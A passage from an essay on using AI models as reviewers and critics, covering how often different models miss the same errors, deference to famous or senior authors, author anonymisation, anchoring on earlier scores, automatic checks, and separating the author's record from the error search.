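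For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran 11 reviewing systems on them, some of which were the same model with different settings. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93. If their misses had been independent, the systems would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. The seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. He thinks a careful reviewer would have asked about this, but he did not test any human reviewers.

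Pooling still caught 22 more errors than the best system alone, which is a large gain. But the 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper including duplicates, and Litvak did not check how many were correct. A person who has to decide from such a long list may overlook a real error in it.

More capable models do not necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correctly chose the better of two replies 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. The three strong models' errors were much more independent of those made by small open models, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a mixed panel of 11 was right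 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so adding weak judges for their independence may not be worthwhile.

A model's family is also a poor guide to its blind spots. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the expectation that a checker from another family would share fewer errors with the original judge, and found that it did not. Pairing a model that tended not to commit to a verdict with a decisive one did help. However, *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that models from different companies had separate blind spots and together caught every planted defect, though there were only five.

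*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of model reviews on material with 150 planted errors. A review by the model that wrote the material and a review by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the model that wrote it found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the stronger outside model, so some of the gain may come from using a better critic. Song also could not confirm that all the records of the same-model reviews were unedited.

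These experiments show that models miss the same problems, but none of them changed the author's name, so they don't show whether models share deference. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. Eight models were asked whether identical code contained a security flaw, with the code attributed either to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer. Most models were less likely to report a flaw when the code was attributed to the senior engineer, but some were more likely to. A mixed panel might therefore include a critic that is harder on senior authors, which would offset some of the other critics' deference. An organisation would have to test its own critics to find out.

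### Hiding the author

Removing names is easy, and it can work well when a label is the only clue to identity. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied copies of a model that saw one another's answers and could then revise their own. For cases where the copies disagreed, they took how often a copy switched to another's answer and subtracted how often it kept its own. For one Qwen model, the difference was 0.608 with labels showing whose answer was whose and 0.024 without them. The models were small, and they answered questions, which is quite different from finding errors in a paper.

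But an author's text contains many other clues, and frontier models have become good at using them. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models recent papers on language processing and asked who had written them, without web access or a list of candidates. Among papers that a detector did not label as AI-written, Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one author for 46% and Claude Opus 5.5 for 43%. Across all 120 papers, Opus 5.5 did so for 35%. Google's engineers did better, at 77%, but they were reviewing their own teammates' work.

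A model's success at identifying an anonymous author depends heavily on how familiar the author is to it. Desai and colleagues also tested anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, and separately had Fable 5.2 rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name. It identified the writer of 76% of the reviews by people it rated as most familiar and none of those by people unfamiliar to it. If the same holds for papers, anonymity will protect unknown authors but fail for many famous ones, whose names probably influence a review most.

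Further editing helps only a little. When Desai and colleagues had another model paraphrase the papers to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying an author fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%. Removing citations to the authors' own work might help, since Opus 5.5 identified an author of 61% of the papers with such citations and 30% of the rest, but only 18 papers had them. Hiding which company's model wrote a text may be even harder. Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

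These rates come from models that were trying to identify the author. A critic looking for errors may never consider who the author is, and nobody appears to have tested whether critics defer to authors they could recognise but whose names they have not been given. Hiding names is therefore still worthwhile, especially for authors the model does not know, but an organisation should not assume that it makes a review anonymous.

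### Instructions to verify or to ignore

An instruction to verify nearly doubled the detection rate of Alharbi's models. It takes almost no effort to add and applies whoever the author is, but it may also increase false alarms. Dong added one sentence to CrossAudit's rulebook telling the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover. In the main comparison, the share of defective programs it flagged rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 21 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from the critic being more willing to object to any program.

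Asking a model to disregard something it has already seen is less promising. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) had eight models score fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes alongside a random number below 4 presented as an earlier score. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw this number. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only about 0.05 points for code reviews, averaged over all the models. In a separate test on a company's data, showing a wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections the model would otherwise have made. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to ignore the earlier judgement reduced the overall effect, although the warning improved accuracy somewhat on the company's data.

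### Collecting the findings first

If a warning does not remove the influence of an earlier opinion, overseers could withhold the opinion until the critic has finished. The critic would receive the work without names, scores or assurances and submit its list of errors. It, or whoever makes the decision, would see the rest afterwards. The critic could then search again and add to its list, so it would still benefit from other people's comments, such as the one that helped Spadini's reviewers notice a second null bug.

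The evidence for having critics list errors before they see a famous name is mostly indirect. In the ICML discussion experiment, for instance, the first speaker had no measurable influence on reviewers who had already recorded their views. No published trial appears to have compared critics that list errors before seeing the name with critics that see it first. Such a trial would need few resources, and the procedure itself adds only one request to the model. The procedure cannot help when the critic recognises the author from the text.

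Even if we withhold opinions and the author's identity from a critic, it needs to know what the work is for. Song found that hiding the original requirements from reviewers from another company slightly improved the results of the two weaker reviewers and didn't help the strongest. But in Dong's study of scientific code, a clearer description of what each piece of code had to do cut the critic's flags on correct code from 69% to 36%. Detection also fell, from 88% to 73%, but sensitivity (d') rose from about 0.7 to 1.0.

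### Checks that do not depend on judgement

A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, and a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules. The author's reputation affects neither. But they check only what someone has specified. Zietsman's tests caught all five planted bugs, including the one that every model missed, but he had written them knowing where the bugs were. Similarly, a valid proof can establish the wrong property.

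In Dong's experiments, an automatic check that traced each number in a scientific report to its source flagged all 49 reports whose numbers did not match their sources. It flagged none of 25 others in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. But the model critic flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason in 21 cases.

Of 140 faulty datasets, an automatic validator caught 92 and the model caught 65. Together they caught 112 and missed 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 26, so this pair came close to the independence that panels of models fail to reach. This is a single result, and it depends on how Dong planted the faults and wrote the validator. But it suggests that the best partner for a model critic may be a check that works in an entirely different way. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of models that review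 hardware designs, similarly recommends using different models or sending their disagreements to a simulator, rather than simply rerunning one model.

Many errors, such as an unsuitable control group or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence, cannot be caught by any test. Critics have to find these by judgement, so automatic checks reduce the harm deference can do but cannot replace the other remedies.

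### Using the name in the decision but not in the search

The main objection to hiding authors' names is that the names carry information, as in the earlier example of senior and junior engineers. A system that ignores the author will waste effort on false alarms about good engineers' code or approve risky code too easily.

The information can enter at the decision instead. Bayes' theorem, written in terms of odds, keeps the two kinds of evidence apart:

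odds of a defect after review = odds before review × P(report | defect) / P(report | no defect)

The author's record should inform the estimated odds, before review, that the work is faulty. The critic's report then changes those odds by a likelihood ratio, which describes how well the report separates faulty work from sound work. An organisation can measure this ratio by planting errors. If the critic has already adjusted its report to the author, the ratio varies from author to author in ways that nobody has measured.

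A harder version of the objection is that reviewers can search better by using the author's name to decide where to look and how hard. This is a fair argument for human reviewers, whose time is scarce, but a weaker one for a model. GPT-5.5, the best critic in Litvak's test, cost about 30 cents per paper, so reading a senior author's work less carefully would save little.

Shahriar and colleagues also tested whether labels make models better at finding real flaws, for instance by prompting them to read more closely when a label names a junior developer. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together by nearly the same amount, and models that changed their answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" often could not identify the actual flaw. Because the researchers had assigned the labels regardless of the code's quality, the labels could not help the models guess which code was faulty. A real author's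 record might help with that guess, but the decision-maker can make it without the critic.

Separating search from decision creates extra work, because the critic will question some odd passages that a senior author had good reasons for. The person who decides may also dismiss a valid finding because of the author's name. But the finding will still be on record, so the organisation can later count how often it dismissed real errors by senior authors, which it cannot do for errors that the critic never reported.
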